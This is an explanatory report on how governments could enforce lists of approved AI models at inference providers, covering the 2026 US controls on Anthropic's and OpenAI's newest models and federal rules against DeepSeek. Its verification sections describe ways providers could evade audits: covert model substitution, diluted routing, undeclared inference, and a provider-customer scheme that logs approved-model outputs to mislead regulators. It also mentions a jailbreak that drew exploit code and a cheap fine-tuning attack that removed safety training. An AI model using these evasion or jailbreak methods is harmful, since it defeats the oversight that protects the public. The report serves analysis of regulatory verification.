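# Enforcing a government list of approved AI models at inference providers

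## What a list of approved models asks of inference providers

A government's list of approved models sets out which AI models companies may offer or people may use. Governments in the United States and China already approve, restrict or ban particular models, by different routes. People sometimes informally call a model on such a list "blessed".

Enforcement falls largely on inference providers, the companies that run trained models for users and return the answers. The public seldom deals with these companies directly. Few users run a large language model themselves, because that takes expensive hardware and engineers. An inference provider may be the model's developer, a cloud company such as Amazon, or a smaller firm that hosts models other people made.

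The provider knows which model it is running, but the user sees only the answer, which does not show which model wrote it. Asking the model helps little. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) instructed models from Google, Mistral and Alibaba to present themselves as Meta's LLaMA, which made questions such as "Who developed you?" much less reliable for identifying them. Even without that instruction, the models gave little more than a family name and a developer. Their answers about their size or numerical precision were correct less than 5% of the time.

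### What a regulator would be approving

A language model is a long list of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. A model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits each is a file of about 140 gigabytes, and anyone who has that file and suitable hardware can run the model. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the file and closed if the developer keeps it private.

Given some text, the model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). If the text is "The capital of Australia is", the weights might give "Canberra" 90%, "Sydney" 8% and "Melbourne" 2%. Sampling picks one token at random according to these probabilities. Operators can adjust the probabilities with a setting called temperature. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. At T = 0.5 it squares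 them, so "Canberra" rises to 99.2% and "Sydney" drops to 0.8%, without any change to the weights.

Log-probabilities are the logarithms of these odds, −0.105 for "Canberra" and −2.53 for "Sydney", and some providers return them along with the text. Auditors can use them to detect shifts too small to see in the words. If the odds of "Canberra" fall from 90% to 88%, the printed answer is nearly always the same, but the log-probability moves to −0.128. But providers can withhold them. Of eleven providers that Cai and colleagues surveyed in March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned values for the top 20 tokens, and four, including Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock service, returned none.

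Quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision, produces small shifts of that kind. For example, 0.7312 might become 0.73. At 4 bits per weight, the 140-gigabyte model shrinks to about 35 gigabytes and costs less to run. The loss of accuracy can be hard to notice. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, Cai and colleagues measured 78.2% for a 70-billion-weight Llama model at full precision and 77.8% for an 8-bit version.

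Fine-tuning goes further and changes what the model has learned by training it on additional examples. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 120 studies on the security of hosted models, cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten examples, for under $0.20, broke the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. A fine-tuned copy has the same size and architecture as the original and can carry the same name, so a regulator that has approved the original knows little about how the copy behaves.

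### The path of one request

When a visitor types a question into the chat assistant on a travel company's website, the company's application adds its own standing instructions, known as the system prompt, and perhaps some retrieved documents. It then names the model it wants and sends all the text either to a provider's endpoint, which is the address for one named model at one provider, or to a router, which is software that chooses which provider will answer.

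OpenRouter, one of the best-known routers, says it has more than 10 million developers as users and passes their requests to over 80 providers. According to OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*, the software compares providers of the requested model on price, speed, failure rate and a few other measures, then picks at random among those close to the best, favoring the better ones. If the request fails, it tries another provider. Two people who ask the same question a minute apart may therefore get answers from different companies' machines. Customers can restrict the choice to certain providers or levels of precision, though the precision filter includes "unknown" as a value.

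The router does not hold the models' weights, so it learns about a model mainly from the provider. OpenRouter's *Provider Integration* rules require each provider to publish a list of its models and the precision of each. OpenRouter also monitors providers' uptime, speed and success with tool calls, and runs its own benchmarks. These checks can reveal that an endpoint works badly, but they don't establish which weights it uses. By default, OpenRouter stores data about each request, such as token counts, but not the prompt or the answer, with exceptions for abuse.

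At the provider, a gateway checks the caller's account, applies usage limits and content rules, and counts tokens for billing. Serving software then groups the request with other customers' requests and runs them together on processors that hold the model's weights in memory. The provider ordinarily sees the prompt unencrypted and controls everything from this point on. According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), a paper on testing endpoints from outside, the provider can serve the named model faithfully, serve a degraded version, substitute a cheaper model, or switch among these from one request to the next. The answer then goes back through the router to the application, with a token count and perhaps some log-probabilities.

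Any number of providers can download an open-weight model, but who holds a closed model's weights varies, even within one cloud. According to AWS's *Data protection* page, Amazon copies a developer's software into accounts that Amazon runs and the developer cannot enter, so the developer sees neither prompts nor logs. AWS's *Data retention* page describes an exception for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whose prompts and answers Amazon shares with Anthropic and which are retained for up to 30 days. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models in its own data centres with no connection to OpenAI's services, while Claude models in the same Microsoft catalogue run on infrastructure that Anthropic manages. An inspector who wanted to see the machines running a model in Microsoft's catalogue would therefore first have to find out which company manages them.

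| Party | Holds the weights | Sees prompts and answers | Knows which model ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | No | Its own | Only the name it requested or got back |
| Router | No | In transit | What the provider declares, plus performance data |
| Inference provider | Yes | Ordinarily all | Yes |
| Developer of a closed model on another firm's cloud | Keeps the original | Usually not | Not directly |
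| Regulator | No, unless a developer hands over a copy | No | Only what others report |

Resellers add another company between the model and the customer. Zhou and colleagues point out that when a reseller attributes its model to an upstream company, the customer can't verify this without additional mechanisms. The extreme cases are services that sell access to well-known closed models without documenting where the answers come from. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call these services shadow APIs in *Real Money, Fake Models*.

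### Licensing a model and accounting for its use

Under licensing, an official examines each version of a model once, looking at its weights and possibly the safeguards around them, and permits or refuses it. For a closed model, a single company can put that decision into effect. When the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models in June 2026, for example, Anthropic disabled both for all its customers, as Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported.

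To account for what it serves, a provider would keep a record that ties each answer to the model and settings that produced it. A useful entry would hold the time, an identifier for the settings, a fingerprint of the prompt and the answer, and a hash of the weights. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and changing any number in the file gives a different string. Designing the format is less difficult than making the entries trustworthy, because the provider writes them, and a provider willing to run a banned model is presumably willing to record the wrong hash.

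Zhou and colleagues reviewed seven groups of standards and regulations, including the EU AI Act and China's measures on generative AI services. None requires that customers be able to verify which model processed a request. Of the 120 studies that Zhou and colleagues surveyed, only 7 concern what they call service integrity, which is whether the provider delivers the service that the customer contracted for.

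### Three claims to check

A regulator who wanted to know whether a provider was keeping to the list would have to check three claims:

1. The endpoint runs the approved weights.
2. It runs them in the approved serving configuration, which covers everything besides the weights that shapes an answer: precision, sampling settings, system prompt, safety filters and routing.
3. The provider is running nothing else.

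Model substitution means answering with a model other than the one named, which makes the provider's claim about weights false. The substitute may be a smaller model of the same family, a fine-tuned variant, or a different model altogether. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, distinguish whole-stream substitution from "dilution", in which only a fraction of requests go to the substitute. If a provider diverts one request in a hundred at random, an auditor who sends 100 requests has a 37% chance (0.99 to the power 100) of never reaching the substitute, in which case even a perfect test of each answer would find nothing.

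Changing the settings makes the claim about configuration false, even if the weights are exactly as approved. Safety filters are the clearest example, since many of them run outside the model. According to AWS, a safety classifier can decline a request to Claude Fable 5, and a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, can then answer it. If a provider switches off such a classifier, the weights still match the approved hash, but the service will answer requests that it declined when the regulator tested it.

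Cai and colleagues count a quantized copy of a model as a substitute model, and its file hash would also differ from the original's. A regulator could instead treat precision as a setting and approve a range. Here quantization counts as part of the serving configuration, but whoever draws up a list has to decide this explicitly, because much of the market serves open-weight models at reduced precision.

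In undeclared inference, the provider runs a model without recording or reporting it, so the claim that nothing else is running is false. Unlike in substitution, every listed endpoint runs the model it is listed as running. An auditor can test them all and correctly find the approved weights and settings each time, while processors elsewhere in the building serve a banned model to customers through a private address. To rule this out, a regulator has to know about all the provider's hardware, including any the provider has not disclosed.

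The definition of service integrity that Zhou and colleagues give shows how far the usual research question extends. Let M\* be the model the customer contracted for, S the system that actually answers, and X the set of requests. The service has integrity if, for every request x in X,

D(S(x), M\*(x)) ≤ ε,

where D measures the distance between two distributions of answers under the published settings, and ε is a tolerance for harmless numerical differences between machines. A further condition requires the bill to match the tokens used. A regulator can adapt this by reading M\* as the approved model in its approved settings and dropping the part about billing. The inequality then covers weights and settings together. It leaves undeclared inference out, because X contains only requests that somebody sent to the service under test.

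### The customer's aim and the regulator's

Most work on verifying models assumes a customer who has paid for one model and may be getting a cheaper one. This customer wants the named model, will report a mismatch, and will help an auditor. That assumption affects what researchers measure. Zhang, Zhang and Qin exclude changes to temperature and reasoning effort from their audit because, they argue, such changes bring no extra profit to a gateway that bills by the token. The exclusion is reasonable for a customer worried about fraud, but much less so for a regulator, who cares about a change of settings if it makes the service less safe, whether or not anyone profits. Overbilling is a serious matter for the customer, but enforcing the list doesn't require checking for it.

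The larger difference appears when the customer wants the banned model, which may be cheaper, better at some task, or willing to answer requests that other models refuse. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a provider that swaps a safety-trained model for a version without that training, so that it can answer requests the original would refuse. Users who wanted those answers have no reason to complain about the swap.

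A provider and a customer can work together to deceive the regulator. The provider sets up an account that nominally uses an approved model and sends that account's requests to a banned one. Everyone else, including the auditor, gets the approved model, so outside tests find nothing wrong. The pair can also falsify the records. For each request, the provider runs the banned model and delivers its answer, then runs the approved model on the same prompt and logs that answer instead. Anyone who later re-runs the logged prompt on the approved weights will get a match. This requires one extra run of the approved model per request, and the banned model's run goes undeclared.

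Zhou and colleagues' survey describes six classes of adversary, none of which is a provider and a customer acting together. Of the 20 defences it examines against a dishonest provider, customers can deploy six without the provider's help. Five of the six protect the privacy of what the customer sends, only one checks which model answered, and all are for customers who want protection.

Some designs include a role for the regulator. *NanoZK* (2026), a method for proving mathematically that particular weights produced a particular answer, allows for an outside auditor, who may be a regulator, without revealing the weights. Such a proof would stop a provider from passing off one model's answer as another's. But it covers only the answers that come with a proof, and a customer colluding with the provider would not ask for one. In that case, the regulator needs evidence that does not depend on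 either party's cooperation, such as the amount of computing the provider's hardware has done.

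## The 2026 US controls on Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and two weeks later it asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 to only a small group of companies at first. Both developers complied, Anthropic within hours. The restrictions worked mostly because all of these models are closed.

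### The executive order of June 2

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 ten days before the order to Anthropic. Much of the executive order concerns defending government networks. Section 3 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) gave a group of agencies 60 days to build a classified test of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency would decide how capable a model has to be to count as a "covered frontier model".

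The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give officials access for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" received it, and help officials choose those partners. A covered model would go first to officials, then to the partners, and later to everyone else. Section 3 contains nothing about checking a model after its release.

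Under section 3(c), no one may read the section as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that, without such a requirement, officials could miss risks if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria for covered models are narrow, or if the review is too short.

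### The June 12 letter and the shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strict classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests or answers that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for defensive cybersecurity.

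Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and hosts its models, then found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit it. The administration and Anthropic disagree about what followed. According to David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It later tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same exploit code.

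Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It required the company to apply for a license before any export or transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* adds that the letter came with a threat of prosecution.

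"Foreign person" covers people living in the United States who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, including some of Anthropic's staff. An inference provider knows a customer's account, payment details and approximate location, but none of these establishes citizenship. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

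### The exemption and Fable 5's return

Lutnick's second letter, sent on June 26, let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a license to organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the annex "at any time", and Fable 5 remained under the original restriction. The State of AI's *US clears Anthropic to bring back Mythos 5*, citing Reuters, put the number of organisations at more than 100.

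Under the annex, Anthropic no longer had to determine whether a user was a foreign national, which it could not do quickly. Instead, it had to check whether the account belonged to a listed organisation, which it could do using ordinary account records. The annex was the closest thing to an allowlist in the episode, but it listed customers for one model rather than approved models for all customers.

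Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30. According to 9to5Mac, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols for future releases, and report malicious activity. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier that Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The system notifies users when it sends a blocked request to Claude Opus 4.8. The new classifier also causes more false alarms during routine coding. Anthropic also wrote that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing unit, had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

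### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI received no such letter, as far as is publicly known. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on June 25 that the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices had asked the company to release its next model first to a small set of approved partners. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI released the model to about 20 partners the next day. According to Quartz (2026), chief executive Sam Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", and that Amazon's Bedrock service would be one route to the model.

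OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* describes the arrangement more mildly, as a preview for partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". The company added that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders. On July 8, less than two weeks later, the administration approved a broad launch.

### The August framework and the word "voluntary"

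The agencies finished the framework by their August 1 deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Officials presented it to a handful of companies on August 4. Sources told Axios that a covered model is a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" (*Scoop*, 2026). The text also states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models once developers have released them, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. A day after the presentation, The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models.

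The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covers. By then the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued four agencies for the records. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*, the group argues in its complaint that the public knows almost nothing about who takes part, how officials select companies, or what legal authority supports the reviews.

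The administration says participation is voluntary. Section 3(c) supports this by explicitly ruling out licensing, and so does OpenAI's description of its delay as a response to a request. On this view, the government tests models and gives advice, and the developer decides when to release them.

Critics answer that developers take part because of what happened to Anthropic. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the export controls are an implicit threat to every later model. On the right, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor for *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime". Smaller and open-source developers worried that customers might come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved",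 according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

Officials' remarks give the critics some support. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency in charge of export controls. In July he told a House committee that companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they skip the voluntary path (S&P Global, 2026). When Lutnick announced Fable 5's return, he said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the government approves nothing.

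The critics are right about the pressure, but a developer that skips the review still breaks no published rule. Commerce would have to send another letter like the one of June 12 to stop it, and the legal basis for that letter is uncertain.

### Is access to a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a notice in which BIS privately tells one company it needs a license for a particular export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to American exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, about specific customers in China. No earlier letter had covered every foreign national.

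Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, examined the two legal grounds Lutnick gave. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows BIS to require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern. The second provision applies to specific countries, including China and Russia, and the lawyers found no precedent for using it against all foreign persons worldwide.

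Whether either ground applies depends on what Commerce was controlling. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes between the weights, the dangerous content that a model can write, and access to the running model. Weights fit the law best, since a company can send a file of weights abroad. But a customer who sends a prompt never receives that file, so a control on weights would apply to some of Anthropic's employees and none of its ordinary users. Dangerous answers might count as controlled "technology" if they contain the information needed to develop or use another controlled item. Lutnick's letter named whole models, however, and according to Mayer Brown it did not identify any such item.

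The remaining question is whether giving someone access to a model counts as an export. Under the regulations, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States has made a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it is a considerable stretch to treat a chatbot's reply as a release of the model. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing of the technology. Three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, treat remote use of cloud software as outside export control as long as no code or technology is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked the power to control it.

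Commerce's strongest reply would be to point to distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a better model's answers. A user who asks enough questions can copy some of the model's abilities without seeing its weights. The Harvard essay compares this to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, which the regulations exclude from deemed exports even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. But distillation is no longer a remote possibility, which weakens the comparison. Anthropic itself has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extract its models' capabilities this way. The government also has a practical case. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, notes that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and describes a fast, sweeping suspension as the conservative move, with the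 technical argument to follow.

The Harvard essay and Mayer Brown also consider other authorities, and each has its own difficulty:

| Possible authority | What it offers | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| An entry for model weights on the export control list | A public rule for all developers | The planned entry belonged to a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration abandoned in 2025 |
| The temporary "0Y521" category for newly controlled items | Published thresholds that developers could plan around | Commerce must first say which technical features concern it |
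| Economic sanctions | Treasury already restricts some cloud services to Russia | Congress barred sanctions on "informational materials", which may include a model's answers |
| The emergency order on foreign threats to US information technology | Broad powers over foreign adversaries | Its drafters aimed it at imports |

### Process and free speech

On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in section 4817(b)(2), whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted. Kessler later told the House committee that there had been no interagency review and that an "is informed" letter does not require one.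 If he is right, officials can cut off hundreds of millions of people's access to a model with less consultation than they need to decide on a single export license.

Legion LegalTech, a company that built its product on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the directive. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) describes Legion's argument that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the export control statute. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which removed most of what Legion wanted the court to overturn.

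The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objects to the letter on free-speech grounds. It compares the letter with the export controls on encryption software that it fought in the 1990s, when courts accepted that code is speech. The comparison is imperfect because the earlier cases concerned people who wanted to publish software, while Anthropic keeps its model private and sells the answers. A challenger would have to rely more on the users' right to receive those answers.

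The other form concerns the terms of Fable 5's return. *Algorithmic Prior Restraint*, an essay on the speechmap Substack, complains that Commerce reviewed the thresholds of the new classifiers in private negotiations, with no published standard and no means of appeal, and so helped decide which questions a model will refuse. Anthropic confirms it worked closely with the government on the new classifier. It also says the classifier targets the one behaviour described in Amazon's report, which makes the intrusion on speech narrow so far. A regulator who approves safeguards along with weights will face this objection every time, because a safeguard is partly a rule about what the model may say.

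In August, federal judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk was unlawful. She wrote that invoking national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported. The case was not about export controls, but her reasoning shows that a court may look at the motive behind a national-security measure.

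### Why the order took effect within hours

These legal doubts did not slow the shutdown, because Commerce had to write to only one company, and that company controlled who could use the models. Customers reached Fable 5 through Anthropic's own services or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Amazon runs copies of the weights in accounts that Anthropic cannot enter, so Rozenshtein's statement that the weights never leave Anthropic's servers is slightly too simple. The shutdown there presumably needed Amazon's help. But Anthropic knew which companies to contact, and all four companies, including Anthropic, are American and have a great deal to lose by defying Commerce.

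Anthropic could also comply without doing what the letter literally required. It could not separate foreign nationals from other users by Friday evening, but it could switch the models off. The episode therefore shows that the government can get a closed model withdrawn quickly, but not that a provider can enforce a rule about which people may use one. The June 26 annex, which worked by naming organisations, is better evidence on that question.

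OpenAI similarly offered the GPT-5.6 preview through its own services and Bedrock, and planned a July launch on hardware from the chip company Cerebras. Each new host is another company that must carry out an order, but the developer chooses its hosts and can name them all.

This kind of recall would not have worked on an open-weight model, because a letter to the developer does not delete the weights from the computers of people who have already downloaded them. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that matched Fable 5's exploit code in Anthropic's tests, comes from Moonshot, a Chinese company known for its open models. The US government is handling Chinese open-weight models separately, through procurement and access rules. Control through the developer also works only if nobody steals the weights and US law can reach the developer.

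### What nobody has shown about the restored models

A shutdown is easy to verify, because anyone can send Fable 5 a request and see that it fails. After July 1 the question was whether customers were getting the version that officials had reviewed. CAISI tested the new safeguards, so the government had some basis for its decision. In its post on the return, Anthropic promised to give officials early access to future models, share new safeguards for testing, and report serious jailbreaks. It did not say how officials could confirm that the model and classifiers in use match the ones they tested.

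The serving configuration will not match the approved one for long, because Anthropic said it would keep refining the classifier to reduce false alarms, and every refinement changes the configuration. Some changes will be improvements, and requiring fresh approval for each would slow down repairs to the safeguards. A regulator would have to decide which changes need a new review, and would need to know when changes happen.

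*Fable's return and fallout* notes that some users reported, days after the relaunch, that the model performed worse than before. The stricter classifier is one innocent explanation, since it diverts more coding requests to Opus 4.8. But altered weights or lower numerical precision could look much the same to someone who sees only the answers. Officials who have neither a reference copy of the weights nor the provider's records would know little more than those users.

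It is also unclear which officials would examine the models. Kessler told the House committee that BIS, which sends the letters, leaves assessing models to CAISI. Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while agencies carried out the June order. Fortune reported that under the August framework, an assortment of officials runs the review and developers should submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. That brings the tested version closer to the released one, but because the framework's text is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether developers have to report later changes.

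The newest commitments come from the companies. On December 3, after a meeting with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, the White House announced milestones under a separate AI accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of 2026, and aims to have a board committee review its compliance by January 31, 2027. An auditor inside the company could compare the running model with the reviewed one, if its contract calls for it. The milestones concern model safety in general and models that gain access to systems in unexpected ways. The White House did not name Amazon or Microsoft, which serve closed models to many customers, among the companies.

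## US rules against Chinese models in government systems and commercial products

The Commerce Department got Fable 5 withdrawn by writing to one company, but a letter to DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot would not recall their open-weight models. Other companies can sell access to these models, including Amazon, Microsoft and smaller hosts such as Together AI and Fireworks, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*.

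Officials have therefore begun with the government's own use of AI, which they control. Since July 2026, civilian agencies have been required to remove DeepSeek's products. Since October, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies, has used a contract clause that favours American models. Neither rule stops private companies from using Chinese models to serve their own customers, and many do.

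### The order against DeepSeek

Department of Homeland Security (DHS) Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01 on July 24, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026), although CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates the letter June 26. He relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets the government bar a supplier's technology from federal purchases and systems on security grounds. The order took effect when he signed it, but DHS did not make it public until October 19, the day before it appeared in the Federal Register.

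An agency that needs a DeepSeek product can ask for an exception. ExecutiveGov (2026) reports that the agency must apply within 60 days of the order's issuance, give a justification such as the effect on a mission-critical function, and describe how it will reduce the risk. Counted from July 24, the 60 days ended around September 22, about four weeks before most suppliers could have read the order.

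The order binds civilian executive agencies. The Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence issued separate orders for their own systems. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) notes that neither of these gives reasons, and that the civilian order is broader. Private businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). Such orders apply to non-federal bodies only as prime contractors or subcontractors, under the regulation published in the eCFR. A software company can therefore run DeepSeek for its commercial customers while keeping it out of its work for the Department of Agriculture.

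Mullin's order excludes DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products from purchases, including approved-product lists and online marketplaces. It also requires agencies to remove those products, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". The removal requirement matters more for enforcement because third-party products may not carry DeepSeek's name. For example, an agency could license a document-search tool that an American vendor built on DeepSeek's weights, with no mention of DeepSeek on the invoice.

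*DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (Wiley, in The Legal 500, 2026) explains that companies whose civilian contracts contain a standard supply-chain clause must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether they or their subcontractors supplied or used DeepSeek, and must report anything they find within three business days. The clause also covers products that a contractor uses to do the work but never delivers. Mayer Brown (2026), which analysed the same statute when the Pentagon invoked it against Anthropic, notes that contractors must pass the clause down to all subcontractors, and that it covers software with "embedded or incidental" information technology.

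The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) oversees compliance. It advises agencies to watch network traffic, log more and flag unusual activity during the removal period. Several agencies already blocked DeepSeek at the network in early 2025. FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it's happened* reports that the Department of Agriculture had stopped one attempt to reach it, and that the Transportation Department at first had trouble blocking all of the application's web addresses. These blocks keep employees off DeepSeek's own website and app, but they don't catch a vendor's tool that sends requests to a copy of the model on an American server, because that traffic goes to an approved American address.

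### DeepSeek weights on American servers

Most of the reasons Mullin gave concern data going to China. DeepSeek stores data on Chinese servers, collects personal information when people create accounts, and receives whatever they type into its applications. Chinese law gives the state wide access to private companies' systems. DeepSeek receives none of this data when an American host runs the downloaded weights, because the prompts go to the host and the weights cannot connect to servers in China by themselves.

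Two of the department's reasons could still apply to the weights. One is that the models may contain malware or other vulnerabilities, but the evidence DHS cited was research on DeepSeek's iOS app, which an American host doesn't use. The other, which MeriTalk reports, is that the models could generate inaccurate, biased or harmful content. That risk comes from the weights themselves, though many models from other countries have it too.

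The order's wording nevertheless seems to cover American-hosted copies. Crowell & Moring's lawyers report that DHS identified DeepSeek's "free open-source" models, as well as its apps, as the source of the threats. On any ordinary reading, a vendor that builds a product on downloaded weights has used DeepSeek's model. "Implementations" could arguably mean only the services DeepSeek itself operates, which would fit the data-transfer reasons better. But a contractor with three business days to report would be unwise to rely on that argument, and Wiley's lawyers tell clients to look for any third-party product created using DeepSeek.

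The phrase becomes much less clear when a product contains no DeepSeek weights. In January 2025 DeepSeek published a version of Meta's Llama that it had trained further on answers written by its own R1 model. An American company can do the same with any base model. The resulting weights come from that base model, yet the company developed the product using DeepSeek, and it may not know this if it bought its training data. DHS could settle this by defining "implementations", perhaps at the yearly review the act requires.

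### The GSA clause, from a ban to a preference

GSA's clause 552.239-7001 covers models from every country, and it became much milder between March and September 2026. The March version, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), allowed contractors to use only "American AI Systems", meaning systems developed and produced in the United States. It prohibited "any AI components manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities". This wording, read literally, would have ruled out France's Mistral as well as DeepSeek, and perhaps even an American model built with a foreign software library.

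The same draft had the strongest disclosure duty of the three versions. A company would have had to disclose every AI system it used in the work within 30 days of winning a contract, and give 30 days' written notice before changing one. If a system chose among several models, it would have had to show each routing decision and the reason for it. Agencies could have run their own benchmarks on the live system at any time without revealing the questions. From the disclosures, an agency would have known which model was supposed to have answered each request, but it would have had to trust the contractor's account.

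The June draft replaced the ban with criteria. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, explain that contractors would have had to "maximize" their use of models that American companies develop, manage and operate. The draft allowed incidental foreign components if they brought no security risk or foreign control. It also divided the supply chain into four roles (developer, system operator, system integrator and service provider), each with its own duties. If a consulting firm had sold an agency a chat assistant that ran Meta's Llama on Together AI's servers, Meta would have been the developer and Together AI the system operator, and both would have owed duties under a contract that neither had signed.

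GSA issued the current version of the clause on September 28 as a class deviation, a standing departure from the agency's own regulations, and it took effect on October 19. It will remain policy until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a formal rule after further public comment, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The clause applies only when a language model is a "material feature" of what the government is buying and government data goes into the model or comes out of it. It still names the four roles but no longer defines them, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). Contractors must now pass the clause down to subcontractors that handle government data while designing, developing, deploying or operating the model.

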